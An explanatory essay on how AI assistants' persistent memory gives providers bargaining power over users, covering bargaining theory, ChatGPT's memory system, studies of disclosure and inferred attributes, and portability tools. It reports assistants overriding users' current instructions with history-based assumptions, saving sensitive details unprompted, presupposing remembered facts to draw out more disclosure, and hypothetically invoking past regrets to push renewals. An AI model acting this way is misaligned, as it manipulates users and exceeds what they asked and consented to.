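# Memory and Personal Data as a Source of AI Bargaining Power

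## Bargaining power, and the three ways memory can create it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Many assistants now have persistent memory, meaning they keep information about a user after a conversation ends and can use it in later ones. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy or a pending divorce in March doesn't have to explain it again in October. Companies and public bodies also store working knowledge in these systems, such as how they price a contract or why an engineer wrote some code in an odd way.

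Such records save effort, but they can also give whoever holds them more bargaining power with the people and institutions they describe. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party because of what each side would lose if they parted or failed to agree. Terms include the price, how much data a service collects, which products an assistant recommends, and how hard it is for an institution to replace a system it relies on.

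The bargaining power comes far more from the record than from the model. A large language model, the part of an assistant that produces text, keeps nothing by itself from one conversation to the next. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes what training has left in the model's weights (its internal numbers), the text the model is currently reading (its context), and outside stores such as logs and profiles, from which the product copies passages into the context. When engineers call a model "stateless", they mean only that the weights stay fixed during use. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers' software must send the whole conversation again with each request, apart from a trial feature that holds a thread for at most an hour after its last use. A longer context enlarges working memory but does not provide storage across sessions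 (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026). What an assistant "remembers" about a person therefore sits in a memory store outside the weights, and the provider (the company that runs the assistant) normally controls that store.

### What each side would lose

A party's outside option is the best it can get if it does not reach or keep an agreement. An employee with another job offer can ask her employer for more money, and the offer helps her even if she never takes it.

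Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, turned this intuition into a calculation. He measured each side's gain relative to no cooperation and asked which deal two rational, equally skilled bargainers would accept. The deal had to leave no alternative that both would prefer, treat the two alike if their positions were alike, and stay the same if options they would not have chosen were removed. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. If the parties can pay each other in money, and an extra unit of money is worth about the same to each party however much it already has, this rule gives both the same money profit over what they would have had without a deal.

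Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant is worth 60 a month to a user and costs its provider 10 to run. A rival charges 15. The rival's assistant is worth 40 to her if she can bring along what the first assistant remembers about her, and 25 if she can't, because she would have to explain herself again.

If the memory moves, her outside option is 40 − 15 = 25. A deal with the incumbent creates 60 − 10 = 50, which is 25 more than she would have elsewhere, while the incumbent earns nothing from her if she goes. They split the extra 25, so the incumbent charges its cost plus 12.5, or 22.5. If the memory stays behind, her outside option drops to 10. The extra to divide is now 40, and the price is 10 + 20 = 30. The incumbent's product is the same in both cases. Writing $v$ for what the assistant is worth to her, $c$ for its cost and $d$ for her outside option, the price is

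$$p = \frac{v + c - d}{2}$$

so each unit by which leaving gets worse adds half a unit to what she pays for staying.

The difference of 7.5 a month gives the incumbent a reason not to build a good export tool. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) finds the same reluctance in a larger model of who should own personalised memory. In that model, no incumbent voluntarily offers portability, which is the ability to take one's chats, memory or settings elsewhere in usable form. Competition for new customers could still lead a real company to offer it.

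Both prices also depend on what the user is assumed to do while she and the provider disagree. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), which treats bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers, distinguishes what a party lives on during a dispute from what it could get by leaving for good. The first shifts the split directly, as strike pay does in a wage negotiation. The second counts only if it beats what the party would have got by bargaining. The prices of 22.5 and 30 hold if the user can use the rival's service month by month until the incumbent improves its offer. If she can only switch permanently, she and the incumbent split the whole 50, so she gets 25 and the price is 35 whether or not her memory moves, since neither exit is worth more than 25 to her. Portability would start to matter again if the rival improved. If its assistant were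 worth 45 to her with her memory, leaving would be worth 30, and the incumbent would have to lower its price to 30 to keep her. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn that apparently minor changes in the rules can change the outcome, so the example illustrates a mechanism and should not be used as a forecast.

Few users negotiate the price of a subscription. A provider that sets a take-it-or-leave-it price can charge up to the price at which the user would switch, which is 35 if her memory is portable and 50 if it is not. If the provider knows that price, she bears the whole loss of 15.

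*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) gives a related account from sociology that is not limited to money. It defines the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, and sets it equal to B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much B cares about the goals that A helps with, and falls as B finds other ways to reach them. These goals can be anything from oil to "ego-support", so the theory also applies to an assistant in which people confide. Emerson also treated power as a property of a relationship in which each side depends on the other. A provider depends on its subscribers, but one with millions of them loses little when one leaves. The weaker side can restore some balance by caring less about what it gets, by finding other sources (which portable memory makes easier), by giving the stronger side more reason to value the relationship,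 or by joining with others so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to.

### Dependence, knowledge and influence

The price example shows dependence, in which memory makes the other side's alternatives worse. This applies to organisations as much as to people. A firm whose procedures exist mainly in one vendor's system has a poor outside option even if rival systems are just as good.

Knowledge creates bargaining power differently, by helping a seller estimate what a buyer would pay. In Nash's model, nobody can gain this way because each bargainer already fully knows the other's tastes and preferences. Real sellers have to guess, and a company unsure whether a user would pay 50 risks losing her by asking 45, so it may settle for less. A record of her income, her deadlines and her failed attempt to use a competitor helps the company guess more accurately. Chen and colleagues distinguish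 a single fact, which saves its buyer one lookup, from a representation of how someone weighs trade-offs, which changes many later decisions.

Someone who knows a user's secrets can also threaten to expose them. Nash's 1950 model excludes threats, because neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. In a later version, which Binmore and colleagues summarise, each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and those commitments set the starting point for the split. If exposure would cost the user in the example 5 a month, her outside option with portable memory falls from 25 to 20 and the price rises from 22.5 to 25. But she can dismiss the threat unless the other side would have reason to carry it out. An established company that exposed its own customers would probably ruin itself, so blackmail is a more plausible tactic for a thief.

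Influence changes what the other side wants. If an assistant persuades the user that it is worth 70 to her, the price with portable memory rises from 22.5 to 27.5, even though she has the same alternatives and has revealed nothing. The larger effect may be on her values rather than on the price. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a process in which people in an unequal relation change their own values until the other side's demands hurt less, while the relation remains just as unequal. A system with a long record of someone's doubts and enthusiasms could plausibly encourage that process.

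This kind of influence doesn't require a commercial motive. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes relational schema lock-in, in which an assistant puts its picture of a user, based on their history, ahead of the user's current instruction without permission. With the history and instruction held constant, people could still finish the task when the assistant substituted a different text, but what they sent followed their instruction less faithfully. When the assistant openly resisted, people completed fewer tasks, but the texts they did send were faithful.

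### Who holds the power

The statement "The AI knows everything about me" doesn't specify who can use that knowledge. A threat model, which sets out who might do harm, how and why, has to answer that question before anyone can choose a defence. Lin sensibly suggests starting by asking where each layer of memory stores its data, who can access it and how long it stays there.

The provider has the widest reach. It can use all three channels because it controls the memory store, sets the price and terms, and earns more when users stay.

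The AI system reads whatever part of the memory store the product places in its context, and it can shape a conversation by what it mentions and what it omits. It does not set prices, and the provider can cut off its access. To hold bargaining power of its own, it would need an aim that can diverge from the provider's, such as staying in service, and someone would have to lose by refusing it. An assistant's extensive memory does not show that either condition is met.

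Outsiders include thieves, investigators with a court order, and whoever buys the assets of a failed company. When the genetic-testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt, a coalition of US state attorneys general negotiated deletion rights and oversight for the genetic data of millions of people, but only after the data had become part of the bankruptcy estate. Chen and colleagues expect the same to happen with personalised memory. Outsiders mostly gain knowledge, since users don't depend on them for a service, but an intruder who could write to the memory store as well as read it might also gain influence.

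A defence against one of these holders can fail against another, or make matters worse. Data portability makes it easier for users to leave a provider but also creates a second copy of their data that intruders could steal. Tight security against intruders does not change the subscription price. The same behaviour can also come from different holders. An assistant that cites a user's past regrets while urging her to renew may be following the provider's instructions or a habit it learned in training, and only the habit calls for retraining the model.

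### Memory power asymmetry

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025), by two business scholars at the University of California, Riverside, is the fullest attempt so far to connect memory and power in one theory. It starts from the observation that people forget, and that this is often a kindness because old quarrels fade and neither party can bring up every past remark in the next argument. A memory power asymmetry arises when one side can record, keep, retrieve and combine a shared history far better than the other, and so can use and interpret it selectively. This differs from the usual economic case of hidden information, such as a seller who knows that a car is faulty, because both parties were present for the history but only one can still consult it.

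They describe the advantage along four dimensions: persistence (how long records last), accuracy (how faithful they are), accessibility (how easily the holder can search and retrieve them) and integration (how far the holder links them across times and topics). Four mechanisms turn this advantage into power. In strategic memory deployment, the system chooses which past episodes to raise during a present decision, for instance by reminding a user that she regretted last January's impulse purchases. Narrative control is the authority to say what happened. If a customer contests a refused loan and the provider produces archived conversations, she has no comparable record to answer with. Dependence asymmetry develops as people rely on the system to remember for them, until they can no longer manage the relationship without its record. Vulnerability accumulation is the gradual collection of information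 about someone's fears, temptations and money troubles.

Dorri and Zwick match each mechanism to the dimensions it rests on. Matching them to dependence, knowledge and influence takes one more step:

| Mechanism | Main dimensions | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic memory deployment | Accessibility, integration | Influence |
| Narrative control | Persistence, accessibility, accuracy | Influence; knowledge when a dispute turns on the record |
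| Dependence asymmetry | Integration, persistence, accessibility | Dependence |
| Vulnerability accumulation | Persistence, integration, accuracy | Knowledge, which can then guide influence |

The theory fits well, but it has no evidence of its own yet. The paper is conceptual and offers propositions for others to test, including that a larger asymmetry raises switching costs (what a user loses or must spend to move to another provider) and that strong portability rights weaken the effect. One experiment it proposes would compare an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years. The paper also treats the AI system and its firm as a single actor dealing with the consumer, and leaves data brokers and other third parties to future work. It is therefore less helpful for identifying who holds the bargaining power a record creates than for explaining how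 the record creates it.

### Power without bad intent

Dorri and Zwick call the asymmetry structural and latent. It is structural because it follows from logging policies and storage, whatever anyone intends, and latent because the party holding the records could use them to exert influence, even if it never does. Even if an assistant never abuses its memory, the user can't reconstruct the past as well as it can, and a user who knows this may start to censor herself. Emerson similarly held that power in general becomes visible only when one side demands something the other would rather refuse, so a long period without abuse is weak evidence of how much power there is.

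Political philosophers have argued over this point for decades. Neorepublicans, a school associated with Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her choices, even if that power is never used. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains, they think the wrong lies in having the power, whether or not its holder is willing to use it. An employee whose boss can dismiss her at will has reason to keep quiet, however kind the boss is. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI and the data collection that accompanies it. Google collects personal data through email and cloud documents, and anyone who wanted to avoid advertising based on that data would have to stop using most of the internet, even for work. The paper also gives technology companies some credit for the controls they have begun to offer users.

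The standard objection is that this makes domination trivial. A strong neighbour could overpower a weak one and a nurse could harm a patient, yet few people would call either relation oppressive. One answer is to count only what a party could do without risking a penalty. A provider's promise not to use health disclosures in setting prices then changes little, because the provider can withdraw it, while a law with real fines does reduce the provider's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also reports a narrower view, on which only actual or attempted interference counts as domination. Bargaining power does not depend on which view is right, because the user in the price example pays 7.5 more a month even though the company has threatened nothing and may simply not have built an export tool.

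## How an assistant builds up its record of a user

In the price example, the user paid more because the assistant's record of her stayed behind when she left. Such a record builds up through ordinary help, without anyone having to compile it deliberately. Software saves information to the memory store, usually in condensed form, then later retrieves what looks relevant and adds it to the model's input alongside the user's new request. This cycle repeats from one conversation to the next.

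### The memory cycle

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, reduce the cycle to two formulas. Let $M$ be the memory store before a conversation and $U$ what the user puts in, which can include an attached document as well as a typed question. A memory writer $W$ decides what to keep. Afterwards the store is

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

so the new memory is the old memory plus whatever the writer adds. When the user comes back with a new request $U'$, a retrieval step $R$ picks out part of the store, and the language model $G$ produces the answer

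$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

An assistant's answer depends on both the request and the memory it retrieves, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers.

A writer seldom keeps a whole transcript, so $W$ includes summarising. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) tested a system in which the model writes a short note after each session and the software appends it to the earlier notes. In one of the paper's simulated conversations, a user mentions changing shifts, and the writer includes this in its note. In a later session about something else, the software places the note in the model's input, and the assistant's reply takes the shift work for granted. The user goes along with this and adds a new detail, which the writer also stores. Retrieving the earlier note therefore affected what the software later had to store.

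Actual designs vary more than the formulas do. The first formula can only add to the record, but Mem0, an openly available memory manager, can also update or delete what it stored. Mem0 runs as a separate program that reads the conversation and selects what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a different group, in which the assistant's own model writes to memory through a tool or built-in interface. At retrieval, the software can give the model every note or only the few closest in meaning to the current message. With narrower retrieval, the assistant repeats less of the user's past back to her, but the provider holds just as much of it, so what the assistant brings up is a poor guide to the size of the record.

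### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

ChatGPT's record of a user has changed from a list of notes to a profile that the system keeps rewriting. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company launched "saved memories" in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes became outdated, so a user who asked for takeaway long after returning home could get suggestions in Singapore.

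In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads across many past chats and writes memories from them without the user requesting it. At first it supplemented the saved list. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a system that bases memory on dreaming for all users and updates entries as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

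OpenAI tests recall with questions, such as which flash equipment would fit "my photography setup", that the model can answer well only if it uses facts about the user. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* reports scores of 41.5% for the 2024 system, 67.9% for the 2025 system and 82.8% for the 2026 system. On questions whose right answer changes with time, the score rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026. The new system also needs only about a fifth as much computing power as the old one to serve a free user. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reported that the rollout would start with paying subscribers in the United States and reach free users within weeks. Until then, detailed records had been mainly a paid feature.

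Assistants also draw on more sources than before. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files in her library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on her plan and region. Connecting email adds messages from other people, such as her landlord, doctor and sister, to what she chose to tell the assistant. ChatGPT can also use remembered details, such as where she lives or what she eats, to write web searches.

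Users can see and control part of this record. They can read and correct a memory summary, which is a profile of the main points that the system writes and updates itself. A list of sources may appear under a personalised reply, and temporary chats create no memories. But OpenAI states that the summary can omit details and that the list may not show everything that shaped a reply, so even a user who reads her summary carefully knows less about the record than the company that stores it.

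### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all from Europe and the United States, who obtained copies of their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them. The files of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. These came from the tool that writes individual memories during a conversation, so the findings describe the older saved list better than they describe dreaming.

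ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected request. The researchers searched the user's triggering message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. An indirect request that used none of the search words would count as unprompted, so the true share may be somewhat lower. Even so, the result fits poorly with OpenAI's later description of saved memories as dependent on strong cues. It fits better with another passage in the company's documentation, which allowed ChatGPT to save potentially useful details without being asked.

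Dash and colleagues then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the content. The model labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, mostly health. Although few entries fell into those categories, 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information. The model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. The 28% figure also reflects a narrow reading of the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. That definition would arguably cover most of what a named account contains.

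The most important finding for bargaining power is that 52% of entries recorded something psychological. One entry noted a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded desires, including preferences and goals, while only 14% recorded emotions. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's memory records lasting motives more than passing moods. They contrast this with advertising platforms, which can work with broad categories of interest. Chen and colleagues rank knowledge of how a person weighs trade-offs above single facts, and a record of someone's goals and fears comes close to that knowledge.

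The memory entries were mostly faithful to what people had said. GPT-4o judged that 77% of them stated or paraphrased something in the user's history, 14% followed from it logically, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the entries with low ratings may have been accurate, because they drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. The headline figure of 84% is a less direct measure of faithfulness. It is the average share of words in an entry that also appeared in the text to which the researchers compared it. That text included memories ChatGPT had already written about the same user, so an entry could score well by repeating an earlier one, right or wrong. The overlap was 47% when the researchers compared entries only with the messages that triggered them.

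As a remedy, Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, which acts before a message reaches ChatGPT. They trained smaller models to predict what memory ChatGPT would extract from a message, so the tool can warn the user and suggest another wording. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewordings as less tied to the user than the originals. Two of the researchers judged that the replies remained useful in 87% to 91% of cases.

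That is encouraging, but the test favoured the tool. The researchers chose messages that had produced a memory at first mention, so they did not have to replay long conversations. In a project that runs for months, the personal context may be what makes the assistant useful. Even a general question about quitting cannabis also gives a hint that matters about who is asking.

### How a remembered detail draws out more

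A record also changes what people say next. Kaneko and colleagues built 300 simulated users from real responses to a US census survey. Each had 24 attributes, including age, income, citizenship, disability and health insurance. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, simulated the users and made a different everyday request to an assistant in each of 80 sessions. The study tested four models as the assistant, two commercial (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two with open weights (DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B).

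In one condition the assistant could read its notes from earlier sessions, and in the other it started fresh each time, but it wrote notes in both. After every fifth session the same model read all the notes and guessed the 24 attributes. Any difference in accuracy between the conditions therefore had to come from how the conversations changed when the assistant could read its notes. Kaneko and colleagues call the share of correct guesses "leakage". They give less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income, and count "undetermined" as wrong.

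After 80 sessions, average leakage was 59.3% when the assistant had consulted its notes and 53.3% when it had not. The gap appeared in all four models, ranged from five to eight points, and generally widened over time. Keeping the notes would therefore have exposed most of this information even if the assistant had never consulted them. Some guesses would also be right by chance, since most people in a survey have health insurance.

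How much is exposed also depends on which model analyzes the notes. When Kaneko and colleagues gave the same notes to Gemini 3.1 Pro with its reasoning mode on, leakage rose to 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without. A thief or later owner of the data can use a better model than the one that wrote it, so an old record can become more revealing even if the user adds nothing to it.

The extra six points come from a feedback loop between the assistant's replies and the user's. Simulated users stated their attributes equally often with and without memory in the first session, when there were no notes to read, and in their opening messages in later sessions. The difference appeared only after the assistant had replied. From then on, 18.5% of user messages stated an attribute outright with memory, compared with 12.1% without it. With memory, 38% of the assistant's replies carried forward something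 known only from an earlier session, often by taking it for granted. Users mostly affirmed it or did not correct it, so a vague cue in the notes could come to be treated as a definite fact.

To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers extended the conversations from session 40 by ten sessions. They deleted every mention of some randomly chosen attributes from the assistant's replies and kept mentions of others. If a mention affected only the user's next message, the deletions should have prevented about 9 first-time disclosures per 1,000 attributes. They prevented 21, reducing the count from 58 to 37, so each mention evidently also made later mentions more likely.

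### Why users cannot easily get out

A user who wants to keep something private can still reveal it by correcting the assistant's wrong assumption or by refusing to discuss the subject. Kaneko and colleagues studied refusals in runs where they barred simulated users from stating their attributes. When the assistant mentioned insurance, users without health insurance refused to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for insured users. After a refusal, the model guessed "uninsured" more often, so its guesses became more accurate for uninsured users (41%, up from 27%) and less accurate for insured users (71%, down from 90%). These figures are correlations, because the simulated users chose when to refuse. Claude's sense of what is sensitive may also differ from a person's.

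If a user ignores the assumption, it tends to stay in the record. Only 3% of replies carried forward a wrong value, but when users were free to speak, they corrected 31% of those errors. The writer recorded 45% of the wrong values again, and the model repeated 33% of them in its next round of guesses.

The simulated users could defend themselves only through conversation. A ChatGPT user can also edit the memory summary, but typing in the right answer discloses it just as surely as saying it in conversation. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces later references, which would stop the prompting in the loop, but it leaves the source in place as a cue.

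In a small pilot, real people behaved much like the simulated ones. Eight participants brought requests from their own lives to DeepSeek V4-Flash over 30 sessions, while the researchers switched its memory on and off in blocks of five sessions. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight attributes directly, but by the end the model had correctly inferred between three and six of them for each person. For every participant, the model first inferred more attributes in sessions with memory than in sessions without it, with totals of 31 and 7. Seven of the eight participants had at least one attribute exposed that they did not remember stating. When the assistant mentioned an attribute, participants left it uncorrected 80% of the time.

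The pilot had only eight people, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The simulated users were told never to contradict their assigned attributes, whereas real people exaggerate, lie and change jobs. A model that knew all the attributes also wrote the users' requests, which may therefore contain more clues than real ones would. But 80 sessions is short compared with years of daily use, and a gap that widens with time could end up larger.

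### Which fixes work, and what they cost

Kaneko and colleagues tried to break the loop at several points, using Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash as assistants. On the user's side, one filter rejected messages that stated an attribute of the user, and a stricter one also rejected messages that hinted at one. The stricter filter relied on the user's true attributes, so nobody could deploy it as it stands, and the researchers treat both filters as idealised bounds. They also tried software that rewrites text to remove identifying cues, either in the user's messages or in the assistant's notes before they were stored. Finally, they gave the assistant a short instruction not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm an attribute unless the user raised it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well a reply fitted with and built on earlier sessions.

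| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant does not consult memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Assistant consults memory, no fix | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Filter on stated attributes | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Filter on stated attributes and hints | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Anonymised user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymised notes | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

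The instruction removes the extra leakage without reducing helpfulness, and it lowers coherence by only 0.3 points, whereas anonymising the user's messages lowers it by 1.2 points. Tools like Attribution Shield, which also rewrite what the user types, may cause a similar loss. The instruction also worked fairly well when stronger models read the notes, except with Kimi K3. That model inferred 58% of attributes from Qwen's notes with the instruction and 62% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

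However, the instruction has two weaknesses as a check on the provider's power. First, it reduces leakage only to the level that the notes produce anyway, and anyone who obtains the notes can still infer about half the attributes. Anonymising the notes lowers that share slightly but makes the assistant noticeably worse at continuing earlier work. Second, the provider decides whether to give the instruction. Users can ask an assistant to stop bringing something up, but they cannot check whether such an instruction is in force or prevent its removal. The provider also decides how many notes the assistant consults. In a further experiment, with a different model playing the users, the gap was smallest when the assistant retrieved only the five most relevant notes, but its replies then scored lower than when it read them all.

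### When the record is wrong

An inaccurate record can still affect how an assistant treats someone. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked them to do six personal tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted 143,616 claims in the replies by whether the three facts supported them. It agreed with a human annotator on 95% of a sample.

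Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were unsupported. Some of these were stereotypes, such as giving a software engineer a minimalist flat, but about three times as many were simply made up. The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 27% for birthday presents, where a model could draw on a stated hobby, and 58% for descriptions of a home it had no information about.

These rates don't measure how often stored memories are wrong. A model asked to describe a home it hasn't seen almost has to invent details, and Dash and colleagues found that only 9% of entries in real ChatGPT memories had weak or no support. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, the judge rejected fewer than 5% of the answers. The models could evidently separate knowledge from guesswork when that was the task, but often failed to do so while helping with something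 else. An assistant's memory writer works on conversations where the assistant is helping with something else, and if it treats the assistant's own words as evidence about the user, it can store a guess as a fact.

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot to test what happens to guesses once they are in memory. Over eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's record grew from about 19 inferred attributes per person to 125. In the second round, it recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one person, and it kept that entry even after the person described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in the seventh. The researchers found no case in which any model removed an inference because later conversation contradicted it. The pilot used only two invented people, and the models were instructed to retain earlier attributes, so it cannot show how often a commercial product would make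 this mistake.

In OpenAI's Singapore example, the assistant acted on a record that was no longer true. A user can easily notice a wrong restaurant suggestion, but a wrong guess about her income or insurance may never appear in a reply, and she can't contest an assumption she doesn't know about. A provider also can't find the most careful model by asking each one to check its own claims. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share among the twelve models, while the outside judge flagged 49%, the highest. Sun and colleagues recommend that memory systems label each entry as stated by the user, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without any evidence, and treat the last kind as guesses.

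## What a user loses by leaving, and what can be carried over

A user can lose a lot by abandoning an assistant's record of her, even one that contains mistakes. If she moves to another assistant, she has to explain again how she likes answers laid out, what her job involves and which suggestions she has already rejected. She may lose the context of unfinished work, such as why she dropped two earlier drafts of a grant application. If she relied on the old assistant to recall her past, she also loses facts she can't tell the new one because she has forgotten them herself. For example, a chat from two years ago may be the only place she can look up which antibiotic gave her a rash.

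These losses are how memory makes it harder for her to switch, and even small ones can keep her where she is. Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten people in their twenties to keep a four-day diary of how they used several assistants, then interviewed them. Four of the ten sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because explaining their background to another seemed more trouble than a better model was worth. One, a wildlife photographer, said Gemini knew he was "crazy about birds". He guessed he could bring Claude to the same point in a day, but found even that too annoying. Dorri and Zwick expect leaving to be hard psychologically as well as practically when the record holds intimate disclosures.

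### When the terms get worse

Economists use the term "hold-up problem" for a situation in which one side invests in a relationship and the other then worsens the terms, knowing that the investment is worth little anywhere else. A user's investment is the time she has spent teaching the assistant. Let $k$ be the one-off cost of rebuilding that knowledge with a rival, and $T$ the number of months she expects to go on using an assistant. If the rival is otherwise just as good and costs the same, her provider can worsen its terms by up to

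$$\frac{k}{T}$$

a month before leaving pays. Suppose that rebuilding would take 12 hours, that she values each hour at 20, and that she expects to use an assistant for another 24 months. The limit is then 240/24 = 10 a month. The provider could take that as a higher price, or as more advertising, tighter usage limits or wider use of her data. An import tool that cut the rebuilding to 3 hours would lower the limit to 2.50.

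If a provider offers everyone the same terms, those terms also have to attract newcomers, who have no history to lose. Hold-up therefore becomes more tempting when the market stops growing, or when the provider can treat old and new customers differently. Users who expect this may tell the assistant less, which makes it less useful to them. A good export tool would reassure them, but the provider can withdraw it later. In *A turning point for AI portability*, the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that helps companies build data-transfer tools, welcomes the raw exports from ChatGPT and Claude. It hopes they will continue but admits that it can't be certain.

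Terms can also get worse for reasons unrelated to lock-in. In August 2024 Inflection AI, the company behind the chatbot Pi, limited how many messages free users could send as it turned towards business customers, according to Data Phoenix's *Inflection AI announces data portability capabilities and usage limits*. At the same time it let users export their conversations, which a company exploiting lock-in would not have done. Inflection was losing interest in its free users, and being able to take their conversations elsewhere helps users in that situation too.

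### Does memory become more valuable the more there is of it?

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) proposes a "Network Effect 2.0", in which an assistant's usefulness grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory. If this is right, a user's second year of history adds more value than the first, and leaving becomes harder at an increasing rate.

Brcic bases the growth rate on two rules of thumb about communication networks. Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network with $n$ users depends on the number of possible pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of $n$. Reed's law uses the number of possible groups, which grows roughly as $2^n$. Brcic replaces users with memories and suggests that value could grow exponentially, because an assistant can draw insights from any combination of memories. If only pairs are counted, doubling a record from 100 to 200 memories roughly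 quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900.

But counting combinations doesn't measure their value. Combining a user's shoe size with her landlord's name, for example, will probably never be useful. It is at least as plausible that a few facts about her work and tastes provide most of the benefit, and that later entries add less or go out of date. Brcic reports that he prefers the assistant with which he has the most history, but he offers no measurements and lists the value curve and the size of switching costs as future work. He suggests measuring how long a new assistant takes to perform as well as the old one, which would be a good test if researchers repeated it with histories of different lengths.

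The evidence so far shows that memory is valuable, but not how fast its value grows. In a study by Kaneko and colleagues, simulated users got better replies when the assistant consulted its notes, and the replies improved further when it read all of the notes rather than a few. These results are as consistent with steady or slowing growth as with Brcic's curve.

The term "network effect" also overstates the advantage that memory gives. A telephone network attracts new subscribers by having more people to call. A provider's long record of one user doesn't help a new user, who would start with an empty memory at any provider. Brcic expects a winner-take-all market, but memory of this kind mainly helps a company keep its existing customers.

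### What can be moved

| What has built up | Can the user take it? | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts | Yes, as a file, from most major assistants | The ability to continue old chats, unless the new assistant accepts the file |
| Memory summary or entries | Usually, as text that the old assistant writes out | Whatever the old assistant omits, and where each entry came from |
| Files | Yes, in ChatGPT's export | Easy links between files and the chats that used them |
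| Learned preferences | Only those that the old assistant puts into words | Unstated habits |
| Provider-held state | No | Hidden reasoning, search passages and compressed context |

Transcripts are the easiest data to obtain, but an export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. *ChatGPT Export Format*, a technical description of the exported file, lists its contents as conversations, uploads, generated images, project items and feedback records. The conversations refer to files by internal identifiers, so a person or program has to match the files to the conversations again.

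Provider-held state is material that only the original company can read or look up. Earendil, which makes tools for AI developers and so has a stake in open sessions, describes it in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026). Some developer services return a model's reasoning as an encrypted block that the customer can store but not open, and that a rival's model can't use. Earendil accepts that encryption can help privacy, since it lets a provider continue a task without storing the intermediate reasoning on its servers. When a provider's own software searches the web, the customer may get the answer and some links but not the passages the model read. Someone who switches providers in the middle of a research project keeps the conclusions but loses some of the evidence behind them.

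### How the import tools work

In March 2026 Anthropic and Google both launched tools for importing memory from rival assistants. The user copies a ready-made prompt into her old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about her, and she pastes the result into the new one. Neither tool connects to the other company's systems.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides an import prompt that asks for instructions, personal details, projects, preferences and corrections, in the user's own words where possible. Claude then extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries that the user can review. The import tool is available on free and paid plans. Anthropic still labels it experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, because its memory focuses on work. Anthropic promises more in *Switch to Claude without starting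 over*, which says an import makes "your first conversation feel like your hundredth". To export memories, a user can ask Claude to write them out word for word.

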